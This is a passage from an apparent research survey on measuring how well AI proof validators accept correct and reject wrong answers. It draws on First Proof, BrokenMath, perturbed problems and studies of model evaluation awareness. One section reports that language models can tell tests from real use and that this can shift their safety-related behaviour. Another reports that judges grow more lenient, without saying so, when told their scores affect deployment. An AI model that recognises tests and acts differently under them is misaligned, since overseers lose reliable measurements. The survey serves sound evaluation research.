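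Hundl and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce errors by up to 46%, depending on bias and on the penalties for mistakes. Presumably people who can't tell a test from a real case have a reason to be careful with both, so blind testing would improve the work itself as well as the measurement of it. Testers could try something similar with a validator by telling it, for every item, that experts may check its verdict.

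Disguising test items well does not ensure that they match real work in difficulty. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe 51 blind cases from the Houston program. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they called 119 of 386 true matches and 106 of 143 true non-matches inconclusive, a result the laboratory counts as satisfactory. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult material, such as bullets from Glock pistols, which tend to mark them poorly. Neuman and colleagues warn that the share of inconclusive results may therefore not represent ordinary casework.

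The law review article quotes a 2016 report in which the US president's science advisers called for test samples "representative of the quality of evidentiary samples seen in real cases". A laboratory's staff can try to meet this standard by looking at real evidence and preparing samples of similar quality, because a bullet is no harder to examine when nobody knows which gun fired it. A validator's testers can copy the wording and format of open problems, but they can't prepare an open problem with a known answer.

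### How well language models recognize tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. Needham and colleagues (2025) had nine models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) built on that benchmark. Both benchmarks use AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In the 2025 benchmark, the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

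Li and colleagues used newer models and 746 transcripts, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so recognition is likely to become more common.

These scores measure how well models can rank transcripts, not how often they label each one correctly. In a side experiment, six models read real coding conversations and classified them as tests about half the time. Li and colleagues also treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a direct question draws attention to the possibility of a test.

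Models internally distinguish tests from real use to some extent, even when they aren't asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and for every model the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such internal signals changed the models' safety-related behavior. These experiments are evidence that recognizing a test can affect behavior, but they do not concern accuracy at judging mathematics.

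Telling planted problems from open ones is probably harder than telling tests from real use, because a validator reads both kinds of problem in the same template with the same instructions, whereas a benchmark question and a real conversation can differ in tone, length and purpose. But the problems themselves still contain cues. One of Li and colleagues' questions was whether the person asking seems to already know what a good response would look like. An exercise with a single numerical answer suggests that they do, while a forum post asking whether anything is known about the general case suggests that they don't.

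### Labelling a problem as open

The most direct experiment would show a validator the same problem and candidate answer twice, labelled first "open" and then "solved". No published study seems to have done this, or to have tested whether validators judge planted and open problems differently because they can tell which are planted. Both effects remain hypotheses, and the evidence for them comes from related experiments.

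In the closest study, *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under prompts that differed only in one sentence about what the scores would lead to. DeepSeek-R1-32B rated 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe when the prompt had no such sentence, but 23.3% when it said that high scores would lead to the evaluated model's deployment. If "safe" counts as accepting a response, f, the acceptance rate for the subtly harmful responses, rose from 67% to 77%, while t, the rate for the harmless ones, rose only from about 91% to 92%.

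Most of the other shifts were smaller, though usually also toward leniency. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or did not change. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this would almost never happen by chance, but they treat the comparisons as independent even though groups of three share a baseline. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. A validator's reasoning may therefore not reveal that a label influenced its verdict.

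Guessing the direction of the effect would also be risky. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated the same answer differently once they could see it in the context of other models, with some raising their ratings and others lowering them.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, took 313 solvable mathematics problems and made 1,102 unsolvable variants by removing information or adding a contradiction. Seven models tried to solve the problems, in some runs with a warning that the problem was very likely unsolvable. The warning made them decline many more of the unsolvable problems but only slightly more of the solvable ones. "Unsolvable" sounds much like "open", but an open problem usually has an answer that nobody has found, whereas these variants have none.

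A validator that responded to "open" in this way would reject more wrong answers and few correct ones, so f would fall much more than t. But the solvable problems ranged from high-school to olympiad level, and a model can often find out that the warning is wrong by solving the problem. A model checking a claimed proof of a research conjecture may have no comparable way to find out that the cue is misleading.

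Xiros and colleagues also trained two classifiers on each model's internal activations, one to predict whether a problem was actually unsolvable and the other to predict whether the model would call it unsolvable. In Gemma-4-31B, the warning changed only the prediction of the model's answer in 55% of cases and only the prediction of actual unsolvability in 8%. The warning seems to have changed mainly the models' answers and, to a lesser extent, their internal assessment of the problem. If validators work similarly, one could reject a proof even when its activations indicate that the proof is sound. However, the classifier for actual unsolvability may partly detect traces of the editing that made a problem unsolvable, so it is an imperfect measure of a model's internal assessment.

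Two examples concern models that solve problems rather than judge answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory*, Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.1 a solved problem but called it "unsolved". A graph is graceful if one can number its points in a certain way, and a graph's line graph has one point for each edge of the original. The problem was whether a graph that is not graceful must have a graceful line graph. ChatGPT found a counterexample and proved that it works, despite the label. But this was one problem, the testers did not try it with a different label for comparison, and they had supplied two background papers.

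According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up when it gave the model the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. That instruction makes sense if models tend to abandon famous open problems, but one success isn't enough evidence that it made the difference.

The earlier cases rule out only the extreme version of the hypothesis. Aletheia's Verifier did not reject every answer to a problem listed as open. Such a cue could also help explain why the Stanford pipeline's f was lower on open questions than on the exam. Measuring t would help separate this explanation from the earlier one, that the wrong answers were easier to reject, because only the cue should also lower t.

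The missing experiment would require few resources. Testers could collect 200 correct and 200 wrong answers to little-known solved problems and have the validator judge each one with an "open" label, a "solved" label and no label. Unpublished results would be ideal, while famous theorems would be unsuitable because the validator would recognize them as solved. If, among the correct answers, the "open" label turned 20 acceptances into rejections and 4 rejections into acceptances, t (the share of correct answers accepted) would fall by eight percentage points, and random variation between runs would be an unlikely explanation.

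Testers can avoid stating a problem's status or state the same status for every item. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the prompt for models attempting problems calls each one a "research-level mathematical conjecture" and allows the verdict "unresolved". If a validator's prompt uses similar wording for open problems, it needs to use it for planted ones too. Testers can also leave out the best-known problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier project that had Gemini choose 500 conjectures about integer sequences and required that none be famous.

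### Checking whether the items look different

Testers can use a simple classifier to check whether planted and open items are easy to tell apart. They take the exact text that the validator will read for each item, including the candidate answer, and label it as planted or open. They train the classifier on some of the items and measure its AUROC on the others. The first version should use only simple features, such as word frequencies, length, number of formulas and topic, so that the testers can easily see which ones distinguish the planted items. If the planted problems are all short and ask for a number, the testers can choose different ones or rewrite both sets in a common style, and then repeat the check.

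The same models should write the candidate answers for both sets. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those from other models, and that which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings. If an older model wrote the answers to the planted problems and a newer one wrote the answers to the open ones, the classifier may separate the two sets by writing style, and the validator may do the same.

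Small samples can make the result inconclusive. With 50 planted and 500 open items in the test set, a classifier that can't tell them apart would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of trials, so a score of 0.55 would neither show a difference between them nor rule one out.

Word counts also miss cues that depend on knowledge. Most language models will recognize "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" as Goldbach's conjecture, even though it reads like an ordinary exercise. Testers should also ask the validator, in a separate run, whether each problem is solved. They should try several wordings, since Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model can work poorly for another.

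If the classifier can separate the two sets, the difference may still be harmless. Testers can group the planted items by how similar the classifier scores them to open ones, then measure f in each group. An f of 5% in the least similar group and 15% in the most similar would suggest that the average underestimates f on open problems. If f is about the same in every group, the visible differences probably matter little.

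If neither the classifier nor the validator can separate the sets, the validator has few obvious cues for treating them differently, but the open problems may still be much harder. Kulkarni and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the converse of their solved question, which asks whether a graph must be graceful if its line graph is. The two questions use almost the same words, so a classifier based on word counts would have little chance of telling them apart. Yet a single counterexample settles the solved question, while the converse is still open and ChatGPT made no progress on it.

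## First Proof and the use of withheld research results

When a mathematician has solved a research problem but not yet published the solution, testers can use the problem as a close stand-in for an open one. The withheld solution gives them an answer key, and it cannot have been in the models' training data. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collected three batches of such results between February and October 2026. It tests systems that solve problems, not validators, but experts graded the solutions to the second and third batches, so testers could also try a validator on them.

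### The first batch

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas from larger works whose main results they thought AI systems of the time could not prove. They posted encrypted answers and released the key on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Anyone could try the questions with any system.

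The First Proof team tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to check whether a model would find an earlier answer that the team didn't know about. To keep the results secret, they switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

Nobody formally graded the answers, and the informal verdicts were unreliable. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six of the company's solutions had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The article also reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up. Quick expert impressions would therefore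 be poor labels for measuring a validator's accuracy.

### How the second batch worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test, which ran from March to June. *Nature* called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Contributors supplied problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most 8 pages that had never appeared in public. Before the test, they wrote a statement about the strategy, the difficulty and how novel the argument was. Another expert checked each human proof.

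The contributors then tried their problems on several current models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. They gave each model 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organizers dropped two other candidates at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. They couldn't screen against GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention.

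First Proof ran the test itself, from 28 May to 1 June. Four systems each had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, with no human help. One was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check an answer. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

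Thirty referees graded the solutions under animal names that hid which system had produced each one. At least two specialists read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that the fix would not need review. A comprehensible and mathematically correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

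### Verdicts on 39 solutions

Server errors left ProofCouncil without a solution to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions. The editors judged 5 flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and 3 in need of major revisions, and rejected 19. If the first two categories count as passes, 17 solutions passed and 22 failed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and Momus on one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's total at "six or seven", presumably because the organizers think ProofCouncil would probably have solved Problem 6 too.

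| Problem | Field | Contributors' account of the work involved | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for someone who knows an earlier paper | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 | 3 |
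| 6 | Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | "Not too long" once one knows a trick | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 | 4 |

The referees repeatedly complained that solutions were meticulous on routine steps and thin on the hardest ones. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 treated easy material at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph with irrelevant citations. Its solution to Problem 4 relied on a theorem that was essentially the one to be proved, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth. That paper contains no such theorem. Its solution to Problem 5 made a subtler error in the step it identified as key, citing a result as holding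 everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes the same complaint about AI-written mathematics in general. He adds that human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show a reader where to slow down. A polished AI proof may have none. A validator that gives every step equal attention will spend most of its attention on steps that were never in much doubt, and a high score for judging single steps may be poor evidence that it would catch an error in the difficult one.

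Some of the failures are less useful as test material. The Momus team reported that at least four model calls showed signs of a timeout or similar fault that had corrupted the runs. In some outputs, the harness's controlling program had inserted disclaimers. Such damaged solutions may be easy for a validator to reject. Momus produced 9 of the 22 failing solutions. If a validator rejected all nine and accepted 3 of the other 13, f would be 14% with Momus included and 23% without it.

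Two of those 13 also contained a statement that they were incomplete. The other 11 wrong solutions covered only five problems and came from systems that ran properly and gave no such warning.

### Testing a validator on the graded solutions

A tester would give the validator each of the 39 solutions with its problem, but without the human proof, the referee reports or the name of the system. The validator's results on the 17 passing solutions would give t, and its results on the 22 failing ones would give f.

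The validator's instructions have to match the labels. Many of the 12 solutions that needed minor revisions were mathematically correct but did not credit earlier work. A validator that rejected them for this reason would seem to have a low t, even if it judged every argument correctly. The instructions should therefore limit it to judging the mathematics. This is easier with the third batch because its referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

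No published study seems to report t and f for an automatic grader on these solutions. The nearest attempt is *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Ansatz, a system with a model that checks each claimed result. On the second batch, this verifier accepted complete solutions to nine of the ten problems, including Problems 4, 8 and 10, for which the referees had passed none of the official solutions. Either Ansatz did much better than the official systems or its verifier accepted wrong proofs. The team describes its figures as model assessments, not expert verdicts. The paper also appeared four months after the human proofs went online, so the runs may not have been blind. Running the same verifier on the 39 graded solutions would help show how far to trust it.

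Another competition has produced the data such a test needs. The data released with *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) list, for each submission, the human evaluation and the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with and without the paper's grading pipeline. Readers can use these data to count how often each grader accepted a submission that people had rejected. First Proof's published reports would allow the same count if someone ran the graders on its submissions.

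### Three wrong solutions out of twenty

The sample is too small to measure f well. If a validator reads 20 wrong solutions and accepts 3, the estimate of f is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

The corrected estimate is too sensitive to f to be much use with an interval this wide. If t is 80% and the validator accepts 16% of the answers to a set of open problems, the estimated share of correct answers could be anywhere from below zero to 17%.

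Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 20 solutions as independent. In the second batch, 29 of the 39 solutions came from systems built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and some were closely related. On Problem 3, for example, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro both relied on a comparison lemma and a tail estimate that their cited sources don't contain. A validator that misses the gap in one is likely to miss it in the other.

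The standard adjustment for this in survey statistics is to count n solutions as about n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of solutions to each problem and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on solutions to the same problem. If the 20 solutions are made up of four for each of five problems and ρ is 0.2, they count as 12.5, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 45%.

A tester would need about 196 independent wrong solutions to estimate an f of 15% to within five percentage points. Getting that many would take about nine batches like the second, each with about 30 referees, and more if the solutions were correlated.

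Graded proofs are easier to get for competition problems. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written proofs graded by experts, who passed 94 and failed 341. If a validator accepted 15% of the failed proofs, the interval would run from about 11% to 19%, again ignoring correlation. The inexpensive judges in that study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.73 on ProofBench and 0.60 to 0.72 on another competition set. The results therefore carried over between sets of competition problems, but this comparison does not test whether they would carry over to research problems.

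A tester can get a precise estimate of f for competition proofs but only a vague one for research proofs, and can combine the two to some extent. If f is about 15% on competition proofs but the validator accepts 12 of 20 wrong research proofs, the sample of 20 is enough to show that the competition rate doesn't transfer. Small withheld sets are better for detecting a large failure of transfer than for estimating an exact rate.

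### Problem 2 and the paper it resembles

A withheld proof can still be very similar to a published one. Problem 2 concerns Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, proved in a 2025 paper that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide if the band bends smoothly and does not pass through itself. Others had already shown that any larger ratio is possible. The lower bound had been a conjecture for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it on and off for about four years.

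For First Proof, he used a different kind of band, made from a strip divided into triangles. An affine map, which keeps straight lines straight, places each triangle in space, shortening the side on the edge of the strip and lengthening the other two. The task is to prove that the limiting ratio is still √3. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply directly because it covers paper, which bends without stretching, and these maps change lengths.

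But its method carries over. Schwartz's proof for the new problem finds two segments across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not cross. It then compares the shape of the strip with the lengths that this arrangement forces. In his statement before the test, he predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He also said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

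Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating the argument in his paper. They reused his terms, such as "T-patterns", and his labels B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness did not cite the paper, and GPT-5.5 Pro cited it only as background to another part of the proof. The referees still passed all three solutions because the mathematics was right.

A validator that has seen the 2025 paper in training can check such a solution by comparing it with the published argument. It still has to do the substantial work of verifying that each step holds when triangles replace smooth bands. But it already has an outline of the whole proof, including the hard step, which it would not have had when judging a proof of the original conjecture in 2020. Its t on these three solutions therefore partly measures how well it can check an adaptation of a known proof.

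Including Problem 2 can noticeably change the average because it supplies 3 of the 17 passing solutions. If a validator accepts all three but only 7 of the other 14, t is 59% with Problem 2 and 50% without it.

The effect on f is harder to guess. Momus's failed attempt applied the 2025 theorem to the new maps, which the theorem does not cover, and so effectively assumed most of what had to be proved. A validator that has learned the paper in detail may detect that the theorem requires lengths to stay fixed, but one that has learned only the famous √3 may accept the citation.

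Some open problems also closely resemble published results, as several Erdős problems did, so testers shouldn't exclude problems like this one. They could use the contributors' statements to sort the planted problems by how close the published work is, and report t and f for each group. With as few problems as First Proof has, though, each group would contain only a handful of solutions.

### Other differences from open problems

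Every First Proof problem has a short proof that its contributor already knows. An open problem may need a hundred-page proof or a theory that nobody has developed. Length alone can change the share of correct proofs that a validator accepts. If a validator wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects a proof when it objects to any step, it will accept 61% of correct proofs with 50 steps but only 13% of those with 200.

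Four of the ten problems also revealed the answer by asking for a proof of a stated result. The conclusion is then known to be true, so a validator can reject a wrong proof only by finding the flaw in the argument. On an open question, a wrong solution may reach a false conclusion, and the validator could reject it by finding a counterexample without locating the mistake. This difference might make f lower on open problems than on planted ones.

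The organizers chose problems that current models failed to solve, which makes the planted set more like open problems because a validator built on those models probably can't compare a solution with one of its own. But failing to solve a problem in 30 minutes doesn't show that a model can't solve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on all ten problems in the screening and then solved Problem 7 inside the Momus harness. GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organizers could not screen against, solved five. Screening removes problems that one generation of models can solve easily, but the next generation may easily solve those that remain.

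Matching planted and open problems by the human effort spent on them would not solve this either. Two mathematicians spent 4–5 months on Problem 6, yet GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both solved it flawlessly. None of the systems made substantial progress on Problem 4, which took Guth about two weeks part-time. If solving ability affects how a validator judges, as the experiments with solved problems suggest, then the time people spent on a problem is a poor guide to the validator's error rate on it.

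### The third batch and the shortage of strong wrong answers

First Proof (2026) announced the results of the third batch on 14 October, after tests that ran from 2 to 5 October. The problems had proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra on its own, Anthropic's Siege harness, ProofCouncil, the MerLean harness, and Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3. ProofCouncil and MerLean used GPT-6 Astra among other models.

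The survey by Jiang and colleagues counts a solution as a pass if the referees' average correctness score is at least 0.5, which still allows minor, easily corrected errors. By this standard, ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system, if citations and exposition are ignored.

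This progress by solvers makes it harder to measure a validator. Of the 50 possible solutions, 27 did not pass. Ten of those came from Humanize, and some of Siege's were blank. Only four came from the two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil. These four matter most, since f tends to be higher for strong models' wrong answers. If a validator accepted one of the four, the 95% interval for f would run from under 1% to 81%.

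A new scoring rule in the third batch probably changed which mistakes the referees saw. Incorrect solutions could lose points, while blanks and openly partial results received zero for correctness. A system that responds to this incentive withholds answers it doubts, so the wrong answers it submits are, as with Aletheia, those its own checks missed. These answers are harder test items, and more realistic ones if systems used on open problems also discard doubtful answers. But the new rule is another reason, besides the changed problems and rubric, to follow Jiang and colleagues' advice not to pool the two batches.

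A model came close to a perfect score even sooner on a similar test in theoretical physics. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) describes TheoPhysEval, for which physicists contributed 50 unpublished results with checkable answers. The organizers at first scored GPT-6 Astra at nearly 90%. When they showed the model the human answers to learn where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them, and a review raised its score to 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, who started the project, does not plan another set because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

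The corrections matter for a validator test because nearly all of the answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. If the first score was 45, five answers were marked wrong and four of those were correct. A perfect validator would accept the four and reject the fifth, so its f measured against the original answer key would be 80%. Withholding a result keeps it out of training data, but it also means few people have checked it. First Proof reduces the risk of undetected errors by having another expert check each human proof and having referees read the submitted argument instead of comparing it with a key.

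### Publication and tests from new papers

On 10 June, First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports and the logs of the second batch. This lets others check the grading, but it also makes the problems unreliable for later tests. A validator with web access can look up the human proof, and a model trained later may have memorized which solutions the referees rejected, which is worse than memorizing the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted this from the beginning and said that published questions could not be reused. FrontierMath and IMProofBench keep most or all of their problems private, so they can reuse them, but outsiders cannot inspect them in the same way.

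New papers are an easier source of test problems. Abouzaid and colleagues describe RealMath, which automatically collects results from papers posted on arXiv, the preprint server, after a model's training data ends. Software can grade the answers because each is a short number or formula. This gives many more items than 30 referees could grade, and testers can refresh them with each new model. But the papers are already public, so testers must keep models from searching the web, and the method favors fields whose theorems produce a definite value. It also provides little evidence about judging proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* mentions a smaller collection, Benchmarks in Leipzig, which has 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, also with unique answers.

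*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a test that is closer to what a validator does. In this test, ArxivMathGradingBench, a verifier has to find errors in arXiv papers whose authors have noted a mistake. These errors occurred naturally and survived in research papers, so they are probably subtler than planted ones. However, they are human errors, and language models may make different ones.

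The labels are less certain than a referee's report. An author may say only that Theorem 1 contains an error. If the verifier objects to Proposition 1.1, which is part of that theorem's proof, the test counts the objection as a hit, even though the mistake could be in Proposition 1.2. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, decides whether the locations match.

First Proof's organizers could test validators on material that has referee-grade labels but is not yet public. In the third batch, the referees met on 8 and 9 October and the results came out on the 14th. In between, the organizers could have run several validators on the anonymized solutions, then published the validators' verdicts with the referees' reports. They could do this with the fourth batch, planned for the first half of January 2027.

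## Altered problems and inserted errors

In First Proof's third batch, the two best systems produced only four wrong solutions between them, and referees had to read each one. Testers can make labelled items much faster by editing solved material. They can alter a problem so that its correct answer changes (a perturbed problem) or insert an error into a correct proof. In both cases, they know the right verdict in advance.

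### A seating problem and a proof about √12

Suppose three people are picked at random from ten sitting at a round table, and the problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of those give three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters this problem by having the three give presentations in a set order. The new problem is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbors, but the middle one must also present second, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so the answer drops to 1/36.

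A validator that judged by its memory of the original problem would accept only 1/12. Its verdicts would all be correct on the original problem, but on the altered one it would reject the correct answer and accept the old one. It would still reject other wrong answers, such as 1/20, so testers need to include the old answer among the wrong ones.

The second example is a proof that √12 is irrational. Suppose √12 = a/b in lowest terms, so that a² = 12b². Then 3 divides a², and since 3 is prime, 3 divides a. Writing a = 3c gives 3c² = 4b², so 3 also divides b, which contradicts the assumption of lowest terms.

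To insert an error into the standard proof that √3 is irrational, a tester replaces the 3 with 12. In the altered proof, 12 divides a², and the next step infers that 12 divides a. Writing a = 12c gives b² = 12c², so 12 divides b as well, and the contradiction appears as before. But the inference from a² to a is invalid, because 12 divides 6² = 36 and does not divide 6. With 4 in place of 12, the same argument would prove that √4, which is 2, is irrational.

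The conclusion about √12 is still true and the outline is familiar, so a validator relying on memory would probably accept the faulty proof, which would raise f. In the seating problem, relying on memory would raise f and also lower t.

### Keeping the solution method or breaking it

Huang and colleagues had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school-competition problems. The original method still solves the first version, which usually only has different numbers. The wording of the second version changes about as little, but the problem needs a different and harder method. A second person checked every new answer. The table shows how often five of the 18 models they tested solved each kind of problem.

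| Model | Original | Altered, same method | Altered, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

Altering problems to change the answer but not the method made little difference to the strongest models. But the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, fell from 32% to 7% on problems from MATH's training set. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was low both before and after the change (5% and 8%), so most of its success on the training problems apparently came from memory.

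The five models in the table scored 14 to 28 percentage points lower on the versions that needed a new method. Part of the drop is because these versions are harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to these versions from each of two models, all to problems that the model had solved in an easier form. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorization, where the model assumed the old conditions still held or applied the old method without checking that it fit. With only 20 cases, the true rate for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

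These models solved problems rather than judging answers, but the distinction between changing the answer and breaking the method matters for validators too. If t falls when testers change the answer and keep the method, the validator was probably relying on a remembered answer. Breaking the method also tests whether the validator notices that a familiar argument no longer applies. Research answers often fail in this way, as when Momus applied the Möbius band theorem to maps the theorem did not cover. But breaking the method also makes the problem harder, so the change in t or f no longer has a single cause.

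### False theorems from recent competitions

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered theorems to make them false, then asked models to prove them. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions. GPT-5-mini read each problem with its solution and wrote a false but plausible version. A medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then reviewed every version, improved the wording, and discarded those that were meaningless or too obviously false, leaving 504. For example, one problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

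GPT-5 accepted the false statement and supplied a "proof" in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate among ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. GPT-5-mini classified the responses by a majority of three verdicts, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it had solved the original problem and 47.7% when it had not. For o4-mini, the rates were 37.1% and 62.5%. Most other models showed a similar gap, but gpt-oss-120B showed almost none. A small model graded the originals as solved or unsolved, so some problems are probably in the wrong group.

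Petrov and colleagues tested models as judges only indirectly. Two Qwen3 models each wrote four responses to a false statement, then judged their own responses in pairs in a knockout tournament to pick the best. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of false proofs from 55.6% to 50.2%. A judge that always picked a response without a false proof whenever one was available would have reached about 43%, so Qwen3-4B achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The experiment doesn't give t or f, because the judge could not reject all four responses.

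The rate of false proofs is also not a reliable estimate of f. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a monthly set of false statements that the testing platform MathArena makes from new research papers. When instructed to "Try to prove the following statement", Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.8% on the March 2026 set, where full marks require not claiming a proof. When asked whether each statement was true or false, it correctly called 60.7% of them false. A validator is already instructed to look for errors, so its f may be much lower than the rate at which a solver goes along with a false premise.

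### Adding true statements to measure t

Every proof of a false statement is wrong. A set made only of false statements can therefore measure f but not t, because it contains no correct answers. As *Euston* (2026) points out, a model that always answers "false" gets a perfect score on such a set.

Some models come close to this behavior. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports the results of giving three models articles from eight journals and asking whether each contained "clear errors".

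In that study, Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B reported them in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. Some published articles do contain errors, but surely not 90% of them. Both models would still score very well if they were tested only on faulty papers.

To measure t, the rate at which a validator accepts correct answers, testers have to add some correct answers, such as the original theorems with valid proofs. Suppose two validators each accept 5 of 100 faulty proofs, so f, the rate for faulty answers, is 5% for both. If one accepts 80 of the 100 correct originals and the other accepts 5, the first is very useful and the second is worthless, because it accepts correct and faulty proofs equally often.

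MathArena ran a small test of this kind with 56 true statements from new papers and a false version of each. The models judged the statements without proofs, so t and f in the table are the shares of true and false statements they called true.

| Model | t | f | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 39% | 2.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 63% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 53% | 59% | 0.9 |

Step 3.5 Flash accepted false statements slightly more often than true ones, though with 56 pairs the difference could easily be chance. Testing only the false statements would have shown that all three models were too lenient, but not that Gemini's verdicts were informative and Step's were close to worthless.

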